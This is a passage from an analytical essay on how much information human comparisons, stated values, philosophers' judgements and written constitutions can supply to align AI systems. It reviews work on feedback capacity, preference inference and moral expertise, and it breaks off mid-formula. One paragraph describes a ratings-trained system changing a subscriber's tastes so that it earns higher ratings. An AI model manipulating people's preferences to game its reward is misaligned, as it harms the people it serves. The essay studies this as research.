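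Asking a new question is usually better than repeating an old one. If three people with an error rate of 15 per cent answer the same question independently, their majority is wrong about 6 per cent of the time, and its verdict carries about 0.68 bits. If they instead answer three unrelated and equally uncertain questions, one each, their answers carry 1.20 bits in total. Repetition makes sense when one particular question matters a great deal, but otherwise it gives the programmer more confidence than he needs.

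### When people don't notice the difference

An even split can mean that the question was a good one, or that nobody noticed what mattered. Suppose two business plans are equally well written, but one depends on a fraud described on page 40. Readers with five minutes will split about evenly between them, and a programmer who saw only the votes would conclude that the plans were about equally good.

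Xing describes this with a small change to the usual rule for comparisons, in which the logarithm of the odds of choosing A over B is just the difference between their scores. Xing writes it as

log-odds of choosing A = η + β × Δ

Δ is how much better A is than B once someone has considered everything relevant. The multiplier β is how much attention the person gives to that difference, and η covers whatever else pulls them towards A, such as its position on the screen or its formatting. If β and η are both zero, the answer is a fair coin toss, which is as unpredictable as an answer can be but carries no information about which option is better.

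When attention (β) is low, the information in an answer is proportional to β², so halving β quarters the information. Suppose the programmer wants to know whether A is one point better or one point worse than B, and will accept a 5 per cent chance of error. Xing's formula gives a minimum of 4 answers if β is 1, and 325 if β is 0.1.

Methods that look for questions with unpredictable answers may therefore collect exactly the questions that people cannot judge. Xing argues that clever selection cannot make up for a lack of attention if it leaves attention unchanged, so it may be worth paying people to go slowly. If ten times the time gave ten times the attention, one slow comparison could carry as much information as a hundred hasty ones, at least while attention remained low. An assistant that pointed out page 40 might help even more. Xing has not tested this on judgements about chatbots,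 but proposes experiments to do so.

How long people take to answer may also be informative. In the experiment with tilted bars, choices carried only 0.0001 bits about how much closer one bar was to the target than the other, while response times carried 0.035 bits. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Websites that collect comparisons could easily record response times, but a slow answer about a business plan might only mean that the person was interrupted.

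Uneven attention can also produce a wrong ranking even when most people pick the better option in every pairing. In Xing's example, A is truly better than B, and B is better than C. With one choice of numbers, people pick A over B and A over C 52.5 per cent of the time each, but they pick B over C 62 per cent of the time because that difference is easy to see. A standard reward model gives each option a single score, and the scores that best fit these votes put B above A. Collecting more votes of the same kind would only make the wrong ranking more certain.

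Xing looked for signs of this in the Chatbot Arena votes. If a single score per model explained all the votes, the log-odds around any loop of models, from A to B to C and back to A, would add up to zero. Xing kept 32 models and 15,001 votes, and found that the part of the pattern that didn't fit this rule was 4.2 per cent of the total, compared with an average of 2.5 per cent from chance alone. The excess was statistically significant but very small. Giving each model a single score lost 0.0034 bits per vote, about a hundredth of what a fairly careful answer can carry. Xing doesn't claim that inattention caused the excess, since different people voting on different prompts could create the same pattern. A small excess also wouldn't show that people were paying attention, because a general liking for confident replies would fit into a single score.

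### Whether more labels can help

*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) draws a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same kind of mathematics. It argues that a system's error has a lower limit that no number of additional labels can remove. If this is right, the table of comparisons above is pointless, because even 25 trillion comparisons might not be enough.

Cao treats human feedback as a channel with two stages. A person's values first shape a private judgement, which the person then expresses in an answer. Neither stage can add information about the values, so the answer can carry no more than the stage with the lower capacity allows. For example, someone with a very clear opinion who may only say yes or no is limited by the second stage. An eloquent person who hasn't thought about the matter is limited by the first. Let C be the resulting capacity in bits.

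The argument then uses Fano's inequality. Suppose there are M possible sets of values, all equally likely, and exactly one is correct. Before receiving any feedback, the learner needs log₂ M bits to identify it. The feedback supplies at most C bits, so the learner still needs at least log₂ M − C.

Now suppose the learner guesses and is wrong with probability p. A helpful observer could supply everything that is still missing in two steps. He would first say whether the guess was right, which takes at most one bit. If it was wrong, he would name the correct set of values, which takes at most log₂ M bits. On average this comes to no more than 1 + p log₂ M, so

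log₂ M − C ≤ 1 + p log₂ M

and therefore

p ≥ 1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M

With a thousand bits to learn and a capacity of 0.40 bits, the learner will be wrong at least 99.86 per cent of the time. Cao multiplies this minimum error rate by the smallest loss from acting on the wrong values to get a lower limit on the average loss.

The mathematics is correct, and the number of labels indeed appears nowhere in the formula. The question is what the learner has received. In Cao's definition the learner acts on a context and a single piece of feedback, Y, and C is the capacity of the channel that produced it. If Y is one answer, the result means that nobody can learn a thousand bits from one answer, which is true but does not show that the second answer is useless. If Y is instead a whole collection of m answers about the same values, it can carry up to m times as much, and the limit becomes

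p ≥ 1 − (mC + 1) / log₂ M

This falls as m grows. For a thousand bits at 0.40 bits per answer, it reaches zero at about 2,500 answers, as in the table.

Another part of Cao's paper lets the information grow with the number of answers in this way, but Cao assumes there that each answer concerns a new target, drawn independently. This is like a game of twenty questions in which the quizmaster thinks of a new object after every question, so earlier answers don't help with the next object. But people who ask about human values usually assume that the values stay much the same between questions, in which case the information from the answers accumulates.

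Xing proves a limit of the same form, but one that adds together the information from all the answers, even if the questioner chooses each question based on earlier answers. So Cao's result limits what one answer can do, and it does not show that more labels can't help. More labels don't help when each carries no information about the difference in question, and systematic mistakes cause separate problems.

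### Agreeing on many objectives

In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) asks how many bits people and AI systems must exchange to agree on several objectives, such as honesty, kindness, fairness and discretion. There are N agents, some human and some artificial, and M objectives. Each objective assigns every possible state of a task a number between 0 and 1, for instance how honest it would be. The agents send messages until their estimates of every objective differ by no more than ε, with at most a small probability δ of failure.

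Nayebi makes the agents as cooperative as possible. They are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and send messages without noise. Each also knows what kinds of thing the others might know. They need not begin with the same beliefs. Nayebi's result is that, in the worst case, they must still exchange a number of bits that grows at least in proportion to

M × N² × log(1/ε)

The proof uses an example in which agents have to communicate. For each objective, every agent holds a private number drawn at random from a large range, and the objective's value depends on the sum of these numbers. Two agents cannot agree on the sum until one has told the other roughly what its number is, and more precise agreement takes more digits. Two agents who want to agree to within 0.01, with a 5 per cent chance of failure, must exchange at least 5.6 bits per objective, according to Nayebi's argument.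 A thousand objectives would take 5,600 bits, or about 14,000 comparisons at 0.40 bits each.

The square of N is harder to justify. Nayebi calculates the number of bits needed for one pair of agents and adds it up over all pairs, which assumes that each message helps only one pair. In this example the agents could pass a running total down a line, and the last could send the final sum back. This would take about 2N messages, and the total number of bits would grow only slightly faster than N. The difference doesn't matter for one programmer working with one system, and Nayebi also regards the number of objectives as the more serious obstacle.

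Nayebi's summary of this and related work, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, concludes that aligning AI systems with all human values is intractable, and recommends a few simpler objectives, such as deferring to people and preserving the off switch. The bound supports this only if human values amount to a very large number of independent objectives. In the proof, knowing everything about one objective reveals nothing about the next. Human values don't seem to be independent in this way. Someone who knows how a doctor feels about lying to patients can make a good guess at how she feels about lying to her accountant. If a few thousand bits generate most of what people care about, as Wentworth's lower estimates would allow, a long list of values need not take many bits to convey.

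One reader of the summary suggested that pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, may already have supplied most of the bits. Human values may be large and complicated, but if a system could work out nearly all of them from its training text given the right pointer (a short instruction that picks out something large stored elsewhere), people would only have to supply that pointer. Someone defending the bound replied that a pointer works only if the system can already distinguish everything it might point to, so the same bits are necessary wherever they come from. The reader agreed, but noted that 30 trillion pieces of text come to about 10^15 bits, more than the network can store, and that some bits are much easier to get than others.

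Both seem to be right. The bound is on the total, and the programmer cares about his share of it. A quadrillion bits of text is a hundred times the highest estimate for a usable description of human values. Most of that text is about things other than values, and much of it is predictable, but nobody had to answer questions to produce it.

An older result by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, on which Nayebi builds, also suggests that pretraining helps. Two agents who begin with the same beliefs can reach approximate agreement in a number of messages that doesn't depend on how many states the task has. A model that has read much of what people have written presumably starts out closer to their beliefs than one that has read nothing. In Nayebi's worst case, though, the agents share beliefs from the start and still need to talk, because each holds a number that the other has never seen.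 How much pretraining reduces the communication needed therefore depends on how much of what people value is private in the same way. A good deal of what they value is already written down in novels, court judgments and letters to newspapers, so the programmer has to ask only about the rest.

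## What more answers cannot settle

A programmer who collects human judgements can outvote random mistakes by paying more people to answer. Averaging does not remove a systematic error, which pushes most people the same way. Suppose he asks which of two replies is better, and each person has a 60 per cent chance of picking the worse one because it is longer and people like length. A majority of 101 people will be wrong about 98 per cent of the time, and asking more people will tend to make him more confident in the wrong answer. If each person instead had a 60 per cent chance of picking the better reply, he would see the same split, so he can't tell from the votes alone whether the majority is right.

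### Splitting behaviour into wants and skill

A person's actions depend on what she wants and how well she pursues it. A woman who loses a chess game to her boss may have wanted to win and played badly, or she may have lost on purpose. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) proved a theorem about this familiar problem in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

They describe a person by two parts. The reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number for how much she wants it. The planner, p, is everything that turns those wants into behaviour, including her reasoning, her biases and her bad memory. Her behaviour, π, is what she would do in every possible situation. A planner and a reward function together explain her behaviour if

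p(R) = π

The theorem assumes the observer knows π completely, so he has nothing more to learn by watching her or asking her questions. He still can't work out R, because any reward function fits π when paired with a planner that ignores the reward and does whatever she does.

For example, suppose she chooses A over B 70 times in 100. Under the usual rule for comparisons, A must score 0.85 higher than B, because the natural logarithm of 70/30 is 0.85. But that rule assumes she tends to choose what she wants. The table lists three other explanations that fit her choices equally well.

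| Explanation | Score of A minus score of B | How she chooses | Predicted choices of A | What she wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly rational | +0.85 | Usually takes the higher score | 70% | A |
| Anti-rational | −0.85 | Usually takes the lower score | 70% | B |
| Indifferent | 0 | Has a habit of picking A 70 per cent of the time | 70% | Neither |
| Biased | −1 | Usually takes the higher score, but with a pull of 1.85 towards A | 70% | B |

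The anti-rational explanation comes from a general construction. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that, given any reward function R, does what p would do given −R. Then −p given −R behaves exactly as p does given R, because the minus signs cancel.

After 100 choices, her true rate could easily be five percentage points away from 70. After a million, it is unlikely to be more than a tenth of a point away, but all four explanations predict the same rate, so the extra choices cannot distinguish between them. The programmer can rule out particular habits by experiment. If he swaps the positions of A and B and she still chooses A, she is not choosing it because it is on the left. He could also ask her whether she likes A, but her reply is also behaviour, and someone who got everything backwards would say she liked A when she disliked it.

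Choosing the wrong explanation of a person's behaviour can lead to very bad results. According to Mindermann and Armstrong, whatever a system does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible. One bit of information would distinguish what the person wants from the exact opposite, but no number of answers will supply it.

### Why simplicity may not help

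Nobody believes that people get everything backwards, and one reason is that it seems a needlessly complicated theory. Perhaps the programmer should choose the pair with the shortest description. To see why this may fail, suppose somebody has written the sensible pair as a program. Running its planner on its reward function produces the person's behaviour. A few more lines turn that behaviour into the indifferent explanation: want nothing, and do this. Therefore

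length of the indifferent pair ≤ length of the sensible pair + c

where c is the length of a few simple instructions. The same inequality holds for the pair with both signs reversed.

So these strange explanations are at worst slightly longer than the sensible one. Mindermann and Armstrong suspect that some are much shorter, because a sensible planner has to include where people go wrong and by how much. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner must include the sizes of these effects and label them as errors, which the indifferent explanation doesn't need to do because it counts nothing as an error.

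This last step is only a conjecture, and a critic pointed out that a long explanation can still be the shortest one available. If human behaviour comes from wants and mistakes, the shortest program that produces it may contain both. The indifferent pair would then be slightly longer, because it has to include that program. The critic added that, by a similar argument, physicists could not find laws of nature, since "whatever happened, happened" also fits every observation.

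Under the usual form of the rule, each extra bit in an explanation's length halves its credibility. If reversing both signs adds ten bits, the sensible pair is about 1,000 times as credible as its opposite. But if the indifferent pair is a thousand bits shorter because it leaves out human error, it is more credible than the sensible pair by a far larger factor. Which pair is favoured depends on how brains produce behaviour, and nobody understands that well enough to write the programs and compare their lengths. This ambiguity is mostly harmless in physics, because theories that make the same predictions are equally useful for building a bridge. It is more dangerous in a system that acts on R, because explanations that predict the same behaviour can imply opposite actions.

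### Assumptions that break the tie

In practice, researchers make assumptions about how people err, and what they can learn depends heavily on those assumptions. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider an observer who watches somebody still finding out what she likes, such as a new subscriber to a film service. If he assumes only that her average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero, he can do well at finding her best option by guessing at each step that it is whatever she chose last. But he cannot reliably learn how much better it is than the others.

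He can learn more if he assumes that her estimates of each option become accurate, and that the probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with her estimate. He can then work out how much she values every option from how often she chooses it. Seventy choices in a hundred would again mean a difference of 0.85, but only if he already knows how consistently she follows her estimates. If she is half as consistent as he thinks, the true difference is 1.7.

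*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out an older result that expert behaviour determines the reward function only up to a term that depends on the situation, so some uncertainty remains even if we assume people are experts. For example, a bonus for entering a room that is cancelled by an equal penalty for leaving it changes no decision, so it cannot be inferred from what anyone does.

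A trained language model might supply the missing assumptions, because it has learned from many passages in which people attribute wishes and mistakes to one another. If it reads that a man keeps missing his train, it will probably infer that he is disorganised rather than that he hates travelling. A programmer who starts from these judgements can dismiss the anti-rational explanation. The judgements come from the people who wrote the text, who also had to tell one another's wishes from their mistakes. Mindermann and Armstrong observe that people often agree about who is being irrational, and conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation.

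That is probably good enough for missed trains, but it is less reassuring where people disagree about what counts as a mistake. A 1984 study found that American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Psychologists also found that people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known decision theory puzzle, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A smoker who says he wants to quit may be failing to act on his values, or he may be telling his doctor what she wants to hear. A model trained mostly on text by doctors might tend to give the first explanation, and records of a million more cigarette purchases would not show whether that explanation was right.

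Evidence from the brain could help. An observer who could see that the chess player had found the winning move and rejected it would have good reason to think she wanted to lose. But the observer would first need a theory of how her mind works to tell which brain activity was the search for a winning move.

### Bias in a few kinds of question

People may judge well in general but badly on a few subjects. Suppose a fraction α of the programmer's questions concern drug doses. He considers two possible worlds, identical except that the higher dose is better in the first and the lower dose is better in the second. People's answers about doses are barely informative. They choose the higher dose with probability ½ + ε in the first world and ½ − ε in the second, where ε is small.

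Each answer about doses supplies on average κ = 4ε × artanh(2ε) units of evidence about which world he is in, or roughly 8ε² when ε is small. If he asks n questions at random, about αn of them concern doses. A standard inequality states that someone with D units of evidence must still choose the wrong world with a probability of at least ¼ × e^(−D). If the wrong choice costs γ, then

expected loss ≥ (γ / 4) × e^(−n α κ)

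When α is 1 per cent and ε is 0.05 (a 55 to 45 split), the expected loss is at least 20 per cent of γ after 1,000 questions and at least 3.4 per cent after 10,000. Reducing it to 1 per cent of γ takes at least 16,000 questions, of which about 160 concern doses. If people split 51 to 49, it takes at least 400,000 questions.

With an oracle that identified the affected questions, the programmer would need far fewer answers. He could ask only about doses, and about 920 answers would be enough to reduce the expected loss to 1 per cent of γ. If the oracle instead flags 90 per cent of the dose questions and 5 per cent of the others, only about 15 per cent of the flagged questions will concern doses, so he will have to ask more than six times as many. He could try to build an oracle by checking a sample of answers against expert verdicts, or by training two models on different data and looking for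 questions where their answers differ. However, both models may well reproduce a mistake that everyone makes.

The calculation assumes that he knows which way the answers lean in each world. Suppose instead that advertising makes 55 per cent of people choose the higher dose in both worlds. The answers then give no evidence about which world he is in, so κ is zero and the bound stays at a quarter of γ however many people he asks. With an oracle that only flags dose questions, he would know to ignore the votes, but he would still need a clinical trial to find out which dose was better.

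### Answers that depend on the asking

People choose differently when told that an operation has a 90 per cent survival rate than when told it has a 10 per cent mortality rate, although the two mean the same thing. They may also prefer A when choosing directly between A and B, then rate B higher. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) uses such findings to argue that people who compare chatbot replies may construct a preference on the spot, from whatever seems relevant, rather than report one they already had.

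According to the paper, somebody who chooses A over B in 75 per cent of contexts can have a genuine but weak preference, and developers can reasonably train on it. This seems right when the contexts differ in ways that matter. But when they differ only in wording, the developers' choice of wordings partly determines the result. If 90 per cent of people choose A under one wording and 50 per cent under another, developers will get 70 per cent by using both equally, and could get anything from 50 to 90 per cent by changing the mixture.

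People also have trouble keeping track of what they chose. In experiments on choice blindness, the experimenter hands participants the option they rejected as if they had picked it, and many don't notice the swap and even explain why they liked that option. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found that people labelling chatbot replies also failed to detect swapped preferences. Reward models trained on the unstable labels looked no different on the standard measures. People may miss a swap only because the two replies were about equally good, but a developer relying on those measures would not discover the problem either way. The paper suggests consistency checks and asking people to state their criteria before they answer.

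A careful AI system could perhaps ask better questions. *Are there alternative to solving value transfer and extrapolation?* discusses a proposal in which the system explains the options and their consequences, and asks people how they would like a question phrased whenever the phrasing would change their answer. The post objects that this works only if the system is already well motivated. The system has to know when a question matters. "Shall I move six centimetres to the right?" is usually not worth asking, but it is if there is a cat between the machine and the wall. The system also has to look for wording that brings out what people really want, even though it may be able to get any answer it likes by changing the wording.

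One commenter replied that a woman could help a friend in this way without knowing what he would value after long reflection. She could even help an alien, the commenter said, if she first took care to learn how its mind worked. The other side doubted that she could learn this by watching the alien. A language model already knows a lot about people, so the objection is stronger against systems that must learn about humans from scratch.

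A capable system might also change the preferences themselves. Suppose a subscriber rates documentaries 7 out of 10 and quiz shows 5, but would rate quiz shows 9 after watching them for a month. With one rating a month, a year of documentaries earns 84 points and a year of quiz shows earns 104. A system trained to earn high ratings would therefore change her taste, whether or not she would want it to. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) shows that existing training methods can create this incentive when they assume that preferences stay fixed.

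A system that gives people accurate news also changes what they want, so forbidding all influence would be a poor solution. The paper compares eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences change, and each either tends to permit influence that people would object to or makes the system too cautious. Asking the subscriber doesn't resolve the matter, because her answer may depend on whether the programmer asks her before or after the month of quiz shows.

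### The case against any fixed specification

If people's values change, a finished description of them might be a mistake even if it was accurate when written. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that no fixed value-object is enough for robust alignment, whether a reward function, a list of principles or a learned model of preferences. Spizzirri calls alignment robust if a system keeps the same underlying commitments as it becomes more capable and meets new situations. The argument has three premises.

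One premise is Hume's point that facts alone don't imply what ought to be done. A person who picks reply A may be expressing a deep conviction, a whim or a misunderstanding, and the record of the choice would be the same in each case. The planner-reward theorem supports this premise, but it shows only that a programmer must add an assumption to the data, not that a fixed assumption must be wrong. Spizzirri also concedes that a specification open to constant revision would not close the gap between facts and what ought to be done, so the premise gives little reason to prefer such a specification to a fixed one.

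Another premise comes from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. If so, any single score misrepresents them. A system could instead keep several scores and discard only the options that are worse on all of them, but it would still have to choose among the rest. Spizzirri argues that it must then use hidden weights, choose arbitrarily or refer every decision to a person. But if two options really are incomparable, choosing arbitrarily between them may not be a mistake. A fixed specification can also include a rule for handling incomparable options. So Berlin's view is a serious objection to a single score, but a weaker one to fixed specifications in general.

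The last premise is that AI systems change the world in ways that alter what value words mean. Suppose developers train an assistant to get people's consent before it acts, at a time when consent means explicit approval. Years later, people trust the assistant so much that they approve things they would once have refused. Spizzirri argues that "consent" now has two possible meanings, and that the original training does not determine which one the assistant should respect. This is the most persuasive of the three premises, and it is a strong objection to fixed lists of rules. It less clearly defeats a fixed procedure, such as acting on what people would endorse after reflection, because a procedure can give different answers as the world changes. Spizzirri replies that philosophers disagree about the right procedure, and that AI's changes to the world might also change how people reflect.

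The paper mainly argues that the usual remedies undermine one another. For example, richer data about choices will contain conflicts between values that have no common measure, and a list of separate objectives will go out of date as their meanings shift. Spizzirri acknowledges that this doesn't prove that every fixed approach must fail. On this view, regular retraining doesn't solve the problem either, because it updates the system's target but leaves it fixed until the next update. To avoid the problem, a system would have to be able to revise both its objective and the concepts it uses to interpret that objective.

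But a system whose values depend on its dealings with people can also influence those people, as in the quiz-show case. Spizzirri admits that such values might drift or be manipulated, and that checking them would be at least as hard as checking a fixed specification. Spizzirri also considers fixed specifications often adequate for systems with a limited task and outside monitoring, and has not shown that values that depend on dealings with people would be safer for other systems.

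### How alignment papers define values

Much of the research that trains AI systems on human judgements does not define the values the systems are meant to learn. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited four influential papers on learning from human feedback, and kept the 94 that focused on values. Of these, 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, and 82 per cent used preferences in their place. About 90 per cent treated values as measurable, 53 per cent treated them as unchanging, and 91 per cent did not name a group whose values the system should follow.

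Some of these figures are shaky. Two people read each paper and agreed 75 per cent of the time on whether it defined values, but their kappa, a score that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.22. They agreed 51 per cent of the time on whether a paper treated values as unchanging, so the 53 per cent figure means very little. The starting papers also made it likely that most of the sample would be about preferences. Still, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of 172 papers, likewise found that definitions of value alignment were often shallow and sometimes missing.

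There can be good reasons to leave values undefined. One paper in the sample of 94 says that developers do not need to settle the philosophy before making an AI researcher safe enough to avoid catastrophe. The InstructGPT paper says that it aligned its model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly its labellers and researchers. But developers who leave values undefined still have to assume something about how choices relate to them. Smart and colleagues found that 87 per cent of the papers relied on maximising some measure of utility, which developers usually estimate from people's choices. A developer who trains a standard reward model on comparisons assumes that people are roughly rational, even if the paper never says so.

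## What moral philosophers can add

A company that doesn't want to rely on unstated assumptions about values might hire a moral philosopher. She could judge particular cases, such as whether a doctor may lie to a dying patient. She could also propose a principle that covers many cases, or a method for deciding what to do when a principle conflicts with a judgement about a case. But the company can already buy thousands of ordinary people's answers, so her contribution is limited to what those answers leave out.

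### Verdicts on cases

A philosopher's yes-or-no answer, like anyone else's, carries at most one bit of information, and less if the programmer can guess it from what other people have told him. If he can predict her answers with 90 per cent confidence, each carries at most 0.47 bits. If she also makes a random mistake once in twenty answers, 0.29 of those bits are noise, which leaves at most 0.18 bits about the right answer.

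According to Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), philosophers' moral intuitions deserve special weight only if they differ from other people's and are better, in the sense that they depend less on factors irrelevant to the truth.

Philosophers differ from other people on some moral questions. Bourget and Chalmers (2023) report in *Philosophers on Philosophy* that about 45 per cent of the professional philosophers they surveyed accepted or leaned towards vegetarianism or veganism. Only a few per cent of Americans call themselves vegetarian or vegan, though more may think they ought to be. A programmer who asks a philosopher about eating meat may therefore hear a view he would not have heard from his neighbours.

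It is harder to show that philosophers' unusual opinions are better. In 1748, a few years before John Newton took command of a slave ship, Montesquieu published a chapter ridiculing the usual excuses for enslaving Africans. Anyone who consulted him would have learned something that no survey of English opinion could supply. But Aristotle had written that some people are slaves by nature, and we can easily pick the right philosopher now because we have already changed our minds about slavery.

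### Whether training improves moral judgement

*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) tested whether philosophical training protects people from irrelevant influences. Its participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, including 104 professors who specialised in ethics, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar. In one, somebody switches the boxcar to a side track, where it kills one person. In the other, somebody pushes a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path, or drops a person there through a trapdoor. Participants saw the two cases in random order.

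Participants also chose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 800 people. One would certainly save 200, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everybody. Some participants read the same choice described in terms of deaths instead. People tend to prefer the certain option when they read about lives saved, and the gamble when they read about deaths. Half the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question, and were told to consider opposing arguments and other ways of describing the case.

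Order and wording substantially affected the philosophers' judgements, at least as much as those of the other academics. The delay did not reduce these effects, and neither did familiarity with the problems, a stable prior opinion about them or expertise in the specific issues. If a philosopher disapproves of pulling the switch only when she has just read about the hiker, her answer reflects the order in which the programmer showed her the cases, so he learns nothing new from it.

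Other studies have mostly had similar results. People judge an act differently depending on whether they imagine doing it themselves or watching someone else do it. Tobia and colleagues found that this affected philosophers about as much as other people, but in the opposite direction, so the philosophers' intuitions were different but not better. Schulz, Cokely and Feltz found that extraversion influenced judgements about freedom and responsibility even among people who knew the free will debate well (*Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, 2011). Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann later tested ethicists and laypeople for five well-known biases. The ethicists showed some of these biases, but did slightly better than the laypeople in some cases.

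The evidence that philosophers are good at reasoning is stronger. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite one study in which philosophers did unusually well on short mathematical problems with tempting wrong answers, and another in which philosophy graduate students were much better than comparison groups, including schoolteachers, at evaluating arguments and evidence. In a study described in Daily Nous' *Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases*, philosophers were better than psychology students at suppressing inferences from a word when those inferences did not fit the context. But they were no less prone to the bias that this skill seems best suited to prevent.

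The case for moral expertise rests more on philosophers' arguments than on their quick intuitions about cases such as the trolley problem. A good philosopher may notice that a company's rule about consent would forbid waking an unconscious patient, or that two of its principles conflict. The company's programmers can check both claims, but they would have to trust a verdict given without reasons. The philosopher can also raise questions they had not thought to ask. Her premises may still be wrong, since many of them rest on the same intuitions about cases.

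### How far philosophers agree on a theory

The programmer could learn about many cases at once from a moral theory. Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong because they break a duty or violate a right, even if they would have good results. Consequentialists judge acts by their results, and virtue ethicists ask what a person of good character would do. In 2020 Bourget and Chalmers asked philosophers which of these theories they favoured. Of the 7,685 people they invited, 1,785 (23 per cent) completed the survey.

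According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 19.7 per cent of those who answered this question chose only deontology, 21.4 per cent only consequentialism and 25.0 per cent only virtue ethics. The remaining 33.8 per cent gave some other answer. Naming one of four answers carries at most two bits. The entropy of the replies measures how much disagreement remains:

−(0.197 log₂ 0.197 + 0.214 log₂ 0.214 + 0.250 log₂ 0.250 + 0.338 log₂ 0.338) = 1.97 bits

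If everyone had agreed, the entropy would have been zero. A programmer who began with no opinion, then set his confidence in each answer to the share of respondents who gave it, would have reduced his uncertainty by 0.03 bits.

The same calculation gives lower figures for several practical questions. The table counts people who chose a single answer and puts everyone else under "other".

| Question | Most common answer | Entropy in bits | Maximum |
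|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion in the first trimester | Permissible, 81% | 0.86 | 1.58 |
| Capital punishment | Impermissible, 75% | 1.03 | 1.58 |
| Diverting a trolley from five people to one | Divert it, 63% | 1.30 | 1.58 |
| Pushing a man off a bridge to save five | Don't push, 56% | 1.43 | 1.58 |
| Eating animals and animal products | Both permissible, 47% | 1.81 | 2.00 |
| Normative ethics | Other, 34% | 1.97 | 2.00 |

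Philosophers agree more about abortion than about which moral theory justifies their view of it. This is possible because the theories imply the same judgements about most everyday acts. A theory would therefore add most in unusual cases, where ordinary opinion gives little guidance and people are least sure that the theory is right.

The survey may exaggerate the disagreement. About 15 per cent of respondents endorsed a combination of theories, and many of those counted as "other" may think that both duties and results matter. Bourget and Chalmers concede in *Editors' thoughts* that the available answers were often compatible with one another and didn't cover every view. They also decline to claim that philosophers tend to converge on the truth. If each philosopher were slightly more likely to pick the right theory than any wrong one, and chose independently, the most popular theory among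 1,741 replies would probably be right. But philosophers read the same books and teach one another, so their mistakes may not be independent.

### What a principle adds to the verdicts it summarises

Suppose the programmer has collected 1,000 yes-or-no verdicts that carry one bit each, and a philosopher gives him a sixty-word principle that predicts 95 per cent of them. Writing down the principle takes about 300 bits and listing the exceptions takes about 290 more, so he can store the verdicts in about 590 bits instead of 1,000. He has learned nothing new about those cases, but he can also apply the principle to the next 1,000 cases without asking anyone. If it remained equally accurate, it would provide about 710 of the 1,000 bits he would otherwise have to get by asking people.

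One such principle, the doctrine of double effect, holds that killing someone as a side effect of saving others can be permissible when killing them as a means of saving others would not be. This would explain why most philosophers would divert the trolley but not push the man, since only the second rescue depends on the man's body stopping the trolley.

But in an earlier study (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order in which philosophers saw such cases affected whether they endorsed the doctrine afterwards. Philosophers who had just judged the cases alike were less inclined to accept a principle that distinguished them. So the programmer should not count a philosopher's endorsement of a principle as further evidence for the verdicts that led her to it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman did not find the effect for every principle they tested, and they describe the evidence for it as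 tentative.

### The information in a written constitution

AI companies now publish long statements of how their models should behave. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 is about 23,000 words long. Anthropic credits Amanda Askell, a philosopher by training, as its main author, and Joe Carlsmith, another philosopher, wrote substantial parts. Under the constitution, Claude should treat moral questions as open and approach them with the rigour and humility it would bring to unsettled questions of fact. The constitution does not commit Claude to deontology, consequentialism or virtue ethics.

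At about one bit per letter, 23,000 words carry some 115,000 bits. The programmer would need about 290,000 comparisons, at 0.40 bits each, to collect as many. The 115,000 figure is an upper limit, because the text also includes explanations, repetition and matters of company policy. If an editor could cut the text to 5,000 words without changing any decision, 25,000 bits would be a better estimate. Even the shorter text would include advice to be honest and kind, which a model could have guessed. If the document settled 2,000 questions that sensible people might have answered either way, it would add only about 2,000 bits to what the model already knew.

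Even 115,000 bits is only about a thousandth of the lowest estimate for an executable description of human values. The document can be this short because it uses words such as "care" and "harm", whose meanings the model has already learned from other text. OpenAI relied more heavily on these learned meanings in October 2026, when it reorganised its Model Spec, the corresponding document for its own models, around five values and retired much of the detailed guidance on style. A shorter document leaves more to the model's judgement, so the philosopher's choice of words and the model's interpretation of them both matter more. Training a model to act on the text is a further problem.

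### Methods for changing one's mind

The philosopher John Rawls described a method called reflective equilibrium. A person compares her principles with her verdicts on cases and, when they conflict, revises whichever she is less sure of, until they fit together. The instructions for doing this can be written in a few hundred bits at most. Following them adds no information beyond what is already in the verdicts, the principles and the method, but it can take years and expose conflicts that nobody had noticed. Two people who start from different verdicts may end up with different principles.

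Surveys of philosophers give little sign that their methods reliably lead to agreement. Among people who answered in both 2009 and 2020, support for most positions changed by less than two percentage points. These are net figures, so individuals may have changed their minds in opposite directions, but that would not have brought them closer together.

A more formal method appears in *Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026), which proposes that an AI system should hold many moral views at once, with some confidence in each. When a new argument or experience gives it reason to change, the system should choose the new degrees of confidence that satisfy the new constraint while keeping this quantity as small as possible:

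sum over all views of new × log₂ (new / old)

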